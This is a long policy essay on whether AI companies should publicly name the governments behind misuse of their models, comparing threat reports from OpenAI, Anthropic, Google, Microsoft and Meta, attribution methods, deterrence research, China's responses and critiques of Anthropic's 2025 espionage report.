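# Should AI companies publicly name the states behind misuse of their models?

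## What the companies publish and how they decide who is responsible

Several large AI companies publish threat reports, which describe cases where they found and stopped people using their models for hacking, propaganda or surveillance. The reports often include what security analysts call an attribution, a judgment about who carried out the operation and for whom. Many attributions point to a government, usually that of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and people disagree about whether a private company should make such accusations publicly.

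The question comes up because AI companies hold evidence that few others have. They can read users' prompts and uploaded files, and check how users registered and connected. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China (the PRC, or People's Republic of China) who asked ChatGPT to edit work reports setting out their plans for building believable Facebook accounts. Facebook's investigators might have seen the accounts, but not the plans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about weapons. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to piece weapons programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas an AI company may catch someone writing the software.

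But the company mostly cannot see what happens to text or code after a user copies it out of the chat window. It also cannot see who gave the user the job unless the user mentions it, and this causes most of the difficulty in attribution.

### How the practice grew

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that five known hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gave each group a code name and described the groups' ties to states in varying terms. It described Forest Blizzard as "linked to GRU Unit 26165", a unit of Russian military intelligence. It said Crimson Sandstorm was "assessed to be connected" to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It named no agency for Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, which it called "Chinese state-affiliated", or for Emerald Sleet, which it called "a North Korean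 threat actor".

The attributions came before the AI evidence. Microsoft already tracked more than 300 groups, 160 of them working for states, by the servers and identities they used. It passed what it knew to OpenAI to help find misuse on OpenAI's platform. Forest Blizzard, which other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear, was already known across the industry as a Russian group. The prompts showed only that it had started trying out a chatbot. The two companies had found no significant attacks that used the models.

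Later reports relied less on existing identifications. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on influence operations, which are efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use*, OpenAI described five, including one by the Israeli company STOIC. Google published on misuse of its Gemini model in January 2025, and Anthropic began its series that March. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI alone had disrupted and reported by October 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, including conventional weapons and biology, for which the company had no list of known hacking groups to match its users against.

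### What each company names, and in what words

Microsoft gives state hacking groups two-word names in which the second word identifies the country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. When it has the evidence, it also names the agency. In 2024 it promised to tell the public about its actions against such groups "as appropriate", which leaves the choice with Microsoft. The Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2026), its latest annual survey of state hacking and cybercrime, covers July 2025 to June 2026, and state misuse of AI is only part of its subject.

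OpenAI usually names a country and then states how much more specific it can be about who was responsible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses the phrase "originating in Russia". OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) also gives a Russian origin and adds that the activity looked like the work of a marketing company. In February 2026, OpenAI attributed activity to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. It was less specific in its latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, of 8 October 2026. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw signs of a link between a campaign in Latin America and a Russian organisation called Politology but made no firm attribution, and that it did not identify the people behind an Iranian campaign. OpenAI's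 titles can be more definite than its text. Its June 2026 report has "PRC-linked" on the cover but describes two groups of accounts, one of which OpenAI could not link to any institution.

Google's security researchers handle this work through Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). Their *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, is the newest report in a series on misuse of Gemini and other AI tools. Earlier reports described actors' ties to states in several ways. In 2025 GTIG wrote of "state-sponsored actors" from North Korea, Iran and China. In early 2026 it used "government-backed threat actors" and added Russia, and a later report described actors "associated with" China and North Korea. For one intrusion, GTIG wrote only of a "suspected PRC-nexus actor". "Sponsored" means that a government pays or directs the actor, while "nexus" means a connection of some kind. Google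 also names particular groups, such as APT42 in Iran, which TechNadu gives as an example.

Meta relies mainly on activity on Facebook and Instagram. Its quarterly Adversarial Threat Reports, which ran at least into 2025, give the country where a network's operators appear to be and sometimes the organisation behind it. In 2023, for instance, Meta linked the long-running Chinese network Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta gets much less evidence from its AI models, because anyone can download the Llama models and run them on hardware where Meta can't see the prompts.

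Anthropic gives each actor a number, such as GTG-14010, and says who it thinks the actor is. It often names institutions. The September 2026 report names a French advertising agency, an Istanbul technology company, Mali's state intelligence service and several Iranian propaganda offices. But in its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the institutions and the countries. The users were working scientists, and the company did not allege that they meant harm. It feared that identifying them could put them in danger.

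An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, describes North Korean workers who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and do the programming once large American companies had hired them for remote jobs. Little of this resembles espionage, and much of it is what any remote programmer does with an AI model. The case involved a state because the wages went to the North Korean government, in breach of sanctions. A company could hardly have learned that from the prompts alone, but the FBI had been warning about the scheme for years. Microsoft also tracks it, and press coverage carried by Fixed Intel names Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet as North Korean groups that use AI in the scheme.

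### The steps of attribution

Investigators often start with the language of the prompts and the place the user connects from, but both are weak clues. OpenAI does not allow access from China, Russia or North Korea, so users there have to hide their location with a VPN, a service that passes their traffic through another country. People in different countries may also share a language. In 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose operators wrote in Korean and kept hours that fitted the time zones of China and the Korean peninsula. Their activity also overlapped with activity that the security firm Trellix had described. This was consistent with what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI wrote that it could not make an attribution on its own.

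Account and network data can be stronger evidence because they connect an account to something outside the chat. In another case from the same report, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside researchers, had also sent fraudulent messages for a hacking group known to security firms. Unrelated people rarely share a mailbox, so the match firmly linked the account to the group. To link the group to Beijing, OpenAI had to rely on other evidence, namely the use of Chinese and the choice of targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and organisations critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

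Users also reveal clues to their identity when they upload internal documents, describe their jobs or ask for help with reports to their superiors. According to Anthropic, one user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. AI companies have this evidence and others mostly lack it. It can be very specific, but it can also be false. A team of Russian drone developers claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify the claim and judged them to be freelancers with ties to a university, not a Russian state entity.

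If the same servers, tools or habits turn up in an older case, the company can adopt the attribution others made then, along with any mistakes in it. Anthropic did this with a Russian espionage operation whose details were "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Analysts also used to take technical skill as a sign of a state's resources, but it is now much weaker evidence. Anthropic warns against relying on it because AI lets a lone criminal run an operation that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

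Companies also consider whom the operation helps. Targets that match a government's known concerns are only weak evidence of its involvement, because people can serve a cause without orders. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found a single operator inventing news stories in favour of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Some of the stories also suited India. The company found no proof that the party directed or funded the work and no evidence that any state did.

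Outside corroboration can come from journalists, researchers or a rival company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic connected the man on the ground to Politology, which also appears in OpenAI's October report, and called the operation "Russian state-directed" without qualification. OpenAI did not go that far. The companies were looking at different campaigns on different continents, so both may be right about what their evidence supports.

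### Four claims that are easy to run together

When a headline says that China or Iran misused an AI model, it may rest on any of these claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

- The operators are in the country. Language, working hours and connection data can support this. It says nothing about a government: Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to the French advertising agency, and found no evidence that any government directed them.
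- Their work serves the country's interests. The support comes from the targets and the message. Patriots and firms hoping for government business can both produce work that fits.
- They work for its government as contractors. Here there has to be a client. OpenAI thought the operators with the Facebook plan were "likely" employees of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as customers.
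- They belong to a named agency. The company has to identify the office and show that the user works there.

Strictly speaking, an operation is state-linked only if the people behind it work for the government, as employees or contractors, or belong to a group the government supports. The companies' terms do not reflect these differences well. Anthropic, for example, uses "state-aligned", which sounds like a claim about interests, even for people it says work inside state bodies.

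Anthropic sometimes rates its confidence in a judgment as low, medium or high, based on how well the evidence supports it. American intelligence agencies use the same scale, on which low confidence roughly means that the information is scant, doubtful or too fragmentary for solid conclusions. Each rating applies to a single judgment rather than the whole case, so an analyst can be sure that an operator is in China but have little idea who pays them. In the September 2026 report, ratings range from low, in a Chinese surveillance case, to high, in an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

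### Three cases from September 2026

The most specific attribution is in the Iranian propaganda case. Anthropic removed three accounts whose users were planning influence campaigns and tied each to a state institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which sits under the culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a command room out of a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. The users had hidden their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude their cities, employers and roles.

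Anthropic had evidence beyond the users' own claims about who they worked for. Documents the users produced carried the institutions' branding in the footer. Public sources confirmed the positions of the people who led the Mashhad command room, and account data and public sources together linked the Bina work to a director-level official. Because this evidence came from different places, a liar would have had to keep all of it consistent over many sessions. But Anthropic wrote that each user worked "within or on behalf of" the institution, which leaves open whether some were outside help. The evidence also does not establish that anyone higher up in Tehran ordered these particular campaigns, although the users described them as part of a state doctrine.

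The evidence of state involvement is less direct in the Uyghur case. A user working in Chinese had Claude help build profiles of Uyghurs in Syria, including members of armed units in the new Syrian army, and tried to recruit people with access to those units by offering money for information. The user picked targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic reasoned that such relatives are useful as leverage only to someone who can coordinate with security forces inside China. The same user also drafted bids and brochures for surveillance products aimed at Chinese government offices, as a vendor would.

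From this, Anthropic concluded with low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security "rather than a state security organ acting directly". The low confidence clearly applies to the choice between a contractor and an official. It is less clear whether it also applies to the link to state security, because both options assume that link and Anthropic elsewhere calls the operation "PRC government-aligned" without giving a confidence level. Readers could therefore think the case weaker than Anthropic does if they remember only "low confidence", or stronger if they remember only "Chinese state security". In a related case, where a user produced briefings on dissidents for Chinese officials, Anthropic judged with medium confidence that a contractor was at work, and noted that some of the documents recommended measures only a government could carry out.

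Attribution goes least far in the anti-torpedo case. Someone in China used Claude to draft a specification for a system that aims and times a ship's defence against torpedoes, along with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a comparison with American equipment. The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic did not believe this and judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer hoping to sell to the Chinese navy, but wrote that it could not attribute the work "to a specific entity or actor".

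The location is fairly clear, and the benefit to the Chinese military is obvious because the navy was the intended customer. Neither fact shows that the user was acting for the state, since arms makers everywhere write proposals in the hope of a contract. Many of China's large arms makers are state-owned, which would blur the line between company and government, but without the firm's name nobody can tell whether this one is. In its heading, Anthropic calls the case "a China-based operation", which the evidence supports.

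## The case for naming states, and whether it deters them

An AI company can ban a hostile user without telling anyone which government the user worked for. Supporters of naming the government argue that targets need to know who is after them, since a police force that can visit their relatives poses a different danger from a harasser acting alone. Other platforms and governments can act on the information, and readers can judge propaganda better if they know who is behind it. Some supporters add that a state should face embarrassment or sanctions for misusing AI, and that these would lead it to do so less.

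AI companies justify naming states mainly as a way to warn others and help them defend themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) that it shares such findings to leave the industry and wider society "better placed to identify and avoid such threats". Operators seldom keep to one platform or one AI model, so each company sees only part of an operation. This reason for sharing findings holds even if no state changes its behaviour. At a panel described in the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action*, speakers from Microsoft, the British foreign ministry and a cyber policy group spoke of "turning on the lights" about who is responsible. Some thought this could also support deterrence, though all of them said attribution should not be an end in itself.

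Naming the state can sometimes get defenders to fix a flaw faster than technical details alone would. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, quote Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), on why her agency had publicly said that Russian military intelligence was exploiting a particular software flaw. She said that network administrators have more flaws to fix than they have time or money for, and that they move quickly when they hear that a state's spies are using a particular one.

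Eichensehr (2020), a law professor, argues that a mix of governments, companies and others should name the states behind cyberattacks, rather than governments alone or a single international body. She thinks this mix is more likely to strengthen defences, deter attacks and keep cyberspace stable.

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 report contains the strongest example so far, a single ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

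In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments online, complaints about her immigration policy from people posing as foreign residents, accusations of far-right leanings and an effort to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

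The status report mentioned a hashtag that OpenAI could check, a slightly unidiomatic Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". Its investigators found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes on the themes in the plan. Many of the accounts had been created in the same few days. In November a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared, and one YouTube channel used both versions. Hardly anyone saw any of this. No video on the channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user's own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

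Other status reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines. The targets included Li Ying, a dissident who posts as "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. OpenAI could match some of the claims to outside evidence:

- The user described a campaign to spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America had reported fake obituaries and photographs of gravestones in 2023.
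- The user claimed that operators had got the X account of another dissident, Hui Bo, restricted and had created dozens of imitations. OpenAI found the account restricted and many imitations in the search results, but could not confirm what had caused the restriction.
- The user mentioned a website with a distinctive name that published dissidents' personal details. OpenAI had exposed a site with that name on its logo in May 2024.

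It could not confirm that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, or that they had sent forged court documents to a platform.

The hashtag is the best evidence, because it was rare and someone who had only read about the campaign would probably not have known it. It does not confirm the staff numbers, which a unit reporting to its superiors might inflate. OpenAI inferred a strategy of "Chinese law enforcement" as a whole from one user's paperwork and from earlier accusations. In 2023 the US Justice Department had accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad in similar ways.

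### What naming China added to the ban

The ban itself did little for the targets. The user lost help with editing, but the operators had already shown in the campaign against Takaichi that they could manage without ChatGPT. So most of the benefit had to come from publication.

The report's naming of the police mattered to the dissidents. A *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on Li's behalf, said the report confirmed what overseas dissidents "have experienced for years". An exile who blames the Chinese police for a swarm of abusive accounts can rarely prove it, but the report contained an operator's own description of the work. The same user also described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's family. Someone who knows that the police are involved can warn relatives in China, which they might not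 think to do about ordinary trolls.

Platforms gained less from learning which state was responsible, because they could search for the hashtags and memes without that information. The link to earlier Chinese operations did help them identify which old cases to compare.

Japanese voters gained the least from OpenAI's report. Takaichi had already won a landslide election by the time it came out, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. OpenAI had found much of its evidence in November, so it might have been able to warn the public before the vote. There was also little propaganda to warn people about, and news coverage must have spread the accusations against Takaichi to far more people than the memes did.

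Some of OpenAI's caution disappeared as the story spread. According to the statement for Li, the user's reports "documented" the number of operators, which OpenAI had presented as the user's claim. OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), an AI incident database entry based on a Taiwanese newspaper story, records coordinated cyberattacks against Taiwan. OpenAI's account was mainly about propaganda and harassment, and Taiwan was a small part of it.

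### Spamouflage and Doppelganger after exposure

Deterring a state means getting its leaders to decide against an operation they would otherwise have ordered. A disclosure can fail to do that and still cause what Egloff and Smeets call "friction", where operators have to replace accounts, servers or tools but their orders stay the same.

Spamouflage, the Chinese propaganda network that Meta tied to individuals in law enforcement in August 2023, has been exposed repeatedly. The website that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 was part of it. Yet in early 2025 an X account was insulting Li and Safeguard Defenders, both established targets of Chinese police operations, and in November the same account posted the hashtag against Takaichi. OpenAI did not explicitly say that Spamouflage ran the Takaichi campaign, but it noted the resemblance and the overlapping targets. More than two years after Meta's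 announcement, people apparently doing the same kind of work for the same employer were targeting a prime minister.

That looks like a failure of deterrence. The operators did lose accounts, but the platforms had removed them months before OpenAI published anything. Nobody knows how much more Spamouflage would have done if no one had exposed it. RUSI's *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* makes the same point about cyberspace generally, where it is hard to show that any particular measure caused a change in the number of attacks.

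The Russian case is more awkward for supporters of naming, because exposure may have helped the operators. Doppelganger copied the websites of newspapers such as *Bild* and the *Washington Post* and planted false stories on them. Researchers exposed it almost as soon as it began in 2022, and repeatedly after that. In 2024 someone leaked about 3,000 files from the Social Design Agency, one of the contractors behind it. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and explained what he found in a podcast interview, Jurecic, Rid and Patja's *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (2024).

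The agency kept a spreadsheet of 163 press reports about its work. In some internal reports, it boasted of the exposure before giving any figures for what its staff had done. A promotional video for Russia's presidential administration mentioned the exposure in its first sentence, along with the name "Doppelganger", which came from the people who had exposed the agency's work. Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client in the Kremlin, and that exposure now "helps an active measure", using the old Soviet term for covert political operations.

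The files show that publicity helped a contractor sell its services, but not that it helped the contractor persuade Germans or Americans of anything. Rid thought the contractor too careless for its claims of success to count as proof. He also described the United States as a harder target than in 2016, partly because journalists now watch for disinformation. Years of exposure presumably contributed to that, so the same news story could make readers more careful and also win the contractor another year's budget.

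Sanctions did not close the agency either. The United States, Britain and the European Union had all sanctioned it by the time VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported on a further leak in 2026. The documents show Kremlin officials overseeing the agency's work, which included election interference and vandalism in France and Germany. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, the leaked files also contain proposals for operations against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries.

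If Rid is right, the way a company describes an operation matters as much as whether it names the state. OpenAI reported that the Takaichi posts reached tiny audiences, which a contractor would struggle to boast about. But its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that the Chinese effort was "industrialized" and meant hitting critics with "everything, everywhere, all at once". A police unit could use that description as strong support for a request for more staff.

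### Research on naming by governments

Most research in this area deals with governments accusing other governments of hacking. Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, found that accused states uniformly deny the charge or decline to comment, "without changing behaviour". Their explanation, which Eichensehr highlights in a review for Jotwell, is that shaming works best where a rule already exists. A government accused of torture usually disputes the facts rather than defending torture. In cyberspace, states still disagree about what the rules are, so an accused government has less to be ashamed of.

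Deterrence may also depend on what happens after the accusation. The security analyst James Lewis, in an article summarised by OODA Loop (2024), said of the hackers that "they know you're not going to do anything". Egloff and Smeets point out that an accused government may even welcome the accusation if it wants to be seen breaking the rules. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better, and that a government should know what it wants to achieve before it accuses anyone.

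Evidence on individual hacking groups is a little more encouraging. *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by graduate students at Columbia SIPA, used public records and interviews to follow groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and one criminal group. Disclosures often disrupted the groups for a while but generally did not stop them, and some may have become more resilient as a result. The exceptions were two Chinese groups, APT1 and APT10. After the security firm Mandiant exposed APT1 in 2013, the group took 153 days to return to normal activity. It stopped recognisable activity after American prosecutors charged five of its members in 2014.

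Criminal charges followed the exposure in both cases, so publicity alone may not explain the results. The word "recognisable" also matters, because a state with several hacking teams can move people from a disrupted group to another. An AI company cannot bring charges, but its report may help a government do so. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* makes a similar argument about sanctions, which are easier to justify once the names are public.

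More recent work casts doubt on the friction as well. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) studied indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and other technical traces defenders use to look for intruders. They searched network traffic records for indicators from two commercial providers, up to 150 days before and after publication. Most pointed to resources the attackers had already abandoned. For one provider, activity had peaked 30 days before publication. The study did not test the effect of naming a state, and an AI company's ban is different because it can shut down an account still in use. But the public report may come months later, as in the Takaichi case, and by then the operators may have moved on.

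Naming could still matter over a longer period. Finnemore and Hollis suggest treating an accusation as a proposed rule against the conduct, which other states can accept, reject or amend. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) uses Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania to argue that repeated accusations could gradually establish such a rule. That is more a hope than a finding about how states behave. It also depends on governments, because states make international law and companies do not. OpenAI can supply the evidence, but its accusation will do little to establish a rule unless governments repeat it.

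### China's replies and the diplomatic cost

China responds to AI companies' accusations in much the same way each time. On 14 November 2025, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about Anthropic's claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for espionage. Spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and without evidence, and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (ministry transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*).

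After OpenAI's February report, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, also said she was "not familiar" with the matter and saw no basis for the accusation, as Savov reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* (2026). A day later she rejected the allegations as completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). In June, OpenAI reported on Chinese propaganda about data centres and tariffs. China's embassy in Washington said it had not heard of that research either, but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*.

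None of these replies addressed the evidence, such as the hashtag, and none announced any measure against OpenAI or Anthropic. Beijing may not be able to do much to OpenAI, which does not allow access from China, but a company with customers or staff there would have more to lose.

China replied more sharply in September 2026, after American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that this time the commerce ministry argued that training one model on another's output is normal practice, that American firms do it with Chinese models too, and that Washington was applying double standards. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on these grounds.

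The difference is probably because the accuser in September was a government and sanctions on Chinese firms were a real possibility. Even then, the threat depended on what Washington did next, and the ministry offered talks on AI in the same statement. The Next Web pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that China had not answered the allegations against individual companies, and judged that the exchange would not change what either side did next.

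Beijing makes accusations of its own. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking China's national time centre with 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons". The ministry said it had evidence but published none with the accusation, according to Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). In July 2026 Beijing alleged that American AI had been trained on Chinese models, as AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026) reports.

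China made the accusation most relevant to AI companies in March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools for finding weaknesses in China's power grids. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao accused Washington of asking big technology companies to serve its military and political aims. She added that China had raised its concern "through multiple channels", so at least some of the response was private. If Beijing regards American AI companies as part of the American war effort, it can dismiss their threat reports as part of that effort too.

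So far the visible diplomatic harm from the companies' reports has been a few hostile sentences at press conferences. Any larger harm is hard to separate from the many other quarrels between China and the United States. Specialists in both countries take the risk seriously. The Carnegie Endowment and a Chinese partner, for example, have published joint work on limiting the "unwelcome effects" of public accusations over cyber operations.

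Official replies from Russia and Iran to the AI companies are much harder to find. The Social Design Agency's files give a limited view of the private reaction in Moscow, where the people selling propaganda to the Kremlin were proud of being exposed.

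## The objection that the evidence is too thin

Readers of a threat report mostly have to take the attribution on trust. The company holds the prompts and account records, and publishing them would expose private conversations and show operators how it caught them. The company also sees only what passes through its own model. If it accuses the wrong government, the correction will probably reach fewer people than the accusation did, and that government can cite the mistake whenever a company accuses it again.

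### The November 2025 espionage report

All of these complaints apply to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into the networks of roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The AI made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery.

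In its full report, Anthropic calls the hackers "a Chinese state-sponsored group", and in a shorter post with the same title it adds that it has "high confidence" in this, but it gives no reasons in either. The next day, Anthropic corrected the post, which had wrongly put the AI's speed at thousands of requests per second, and a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the accusation. A company can fix a wrong number with a note, but a note would hardly undo an accusation that a foreign ministry has already had to answer.

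Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

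The holiday suggests where the hackers lived. Office hours suggest a salaried job, but it could be at a private firm, and the choice of targets shows only whose interests the work served. The link to the state therefore depends mainly on the overlap with earlier groups, and outsiders would need to know what overlapped. A server that only one group had ever used would be strong evidence. But Anthropic wrote that these hackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools, and sharing those would be almost no evidence because anyone can download them. What Klein held back may justify Anthropic's high confidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

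### What the critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf" and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Like most of the criticism, his complaint was not about China. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that without such indicators, other organisations cannot check whether the same hackers got into their networks too.

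Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with coming forward but wanted to know which tasks the AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in. Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that much of the story was plausible but probably overstated. These doubts could be justified even if the hackers were Chinese spies.

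A few people questioned the attribution. The Debrief pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it linked the hackers to China. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, the commentator Arnaud Bertrand gave the report to Claude and asked whether it contained any evidence of Chinese state sponsorship, and Claude answered no. A human reader would have to agree, but this only shows that Anthropic left the evidence out of the report.

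Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model, whose maker was likely to catch them, when they could build something of their own. She suggested that "they did want to be seen", as a message to Washington. That would explain why they chose Claude, and China could still be responsible. The Stack reported that the security researcher known as The Grugq raised a similar question, asking why China's hackers need Anthropic if China is doing so well in AI.

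Later cases make the choice to use an American model look less odd. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese state security bureau that used Claude for daily briefings, and a military researcher in China who used Claude as well as a model on an internal network. Anthropic made those attributions too, so they are not independent support. But OpenAI's account of the police user who had its model polish status reports supports the same conclusion. People who work for the Chinese state seem to use American models, even for work they would want to hide.

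Klein responded to the complaint about indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but that they were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Private sharing helps the recipients defend themselves, and one of them could in principle confirm the link to China, but it doesn't help organisations without an agreement. Publishing indicators was possible in a case of this kind. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had done so a month earlier, in a report on suspected Chinese hackers who used AI.

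### How security firms have handled attribution

Other private companies were accusing governments of hacking long before AI companies did, and some published far more evidence. In 2010 the security firm Mandiant wrote that China's government might be authorising a wave of hacking, but that there was "no way to determine the extent of its involvement". Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) accused a specific Chinese army unit, Unit 61398, and set out the reasons.

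Mandiant observed the hackers log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times. In more than 97% of sessions, they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant traced the activity to four networks in the city, two of which serve the district where the unit has a 12-storey building. One hacker gave that district as his location. The unit required its staff to know English and network operations, and 87% of the 141 victims were headquartered in countries where English is the native language. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators and videos of the hackers at work.

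None of this evidence directly shows that the hackers worked inside the building. Mandiant based its conclusion on the match in location, mission and resources. The only other explanation it could think of was that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had spent years doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". Readers can judge how likely that is, but they could not make a similar judgment from Anthropic's report.

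Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, called the decision to publish "painstaking", because Mandiant risked losing much of its ability to watch the group. This was less of a risk for Anthropic, which had already banned the accounts, but publishing details could still have helped the hackers avoid detection next time. Anthropic also had less to publish. It mapped the campaign in ten days and saw only the use of Claude, whereas Mandiant had investigated break-ins at the victims over seven years.

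The Russian security company Kaspersky prefers to say less about who is responsible. Its paper *The complexities of public attribution* explains that security researchers tend to describe clues, such as the attackers' language, the location of the targets and the indicators, and leave accusations to governments. Mandiant did not follow this custom, and group nicknames such as Fancy Bear often give the country away. But the custom would have suited the evidence Klein described. Anthropic could have reported that the hackers kept Chinese office hours and resembled certain earlier groups, which would have given readers the reasons along with the suspicion.

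The risk of accusing too early became clear in February 2018, when malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. It knocked the website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that the malware resembled earlier work by the North Korean group Lazarus and two Chinese groups, as well as NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. Some of the shared code was publicly available. Others had been quick to accuse particular groups, but Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory.

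The best clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus was a false flag, planted to make the attack look like another group's work. Kaspersky's analysts explain how they found out on the company's research site, Securelist. Programs built with Microsoft's software usually carry a hidden record of the tools that made them. Olympic Destroyer's record exactly matched one from Lazarus malware, but it listed a version of Microsoft's software too old to have produced the program. The attackers had copied the record. They apparently forgot to do so in a later version of the malware, which they compiled in a hurry after the attack.

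Kaspersky's researchers at first leaned towards blaming Lazarus. According to Kaspersky, they looked again after an investigation at an affected site in South Korea turned up details that did not fit. They had not published the accusation, so they did not have to retract it.

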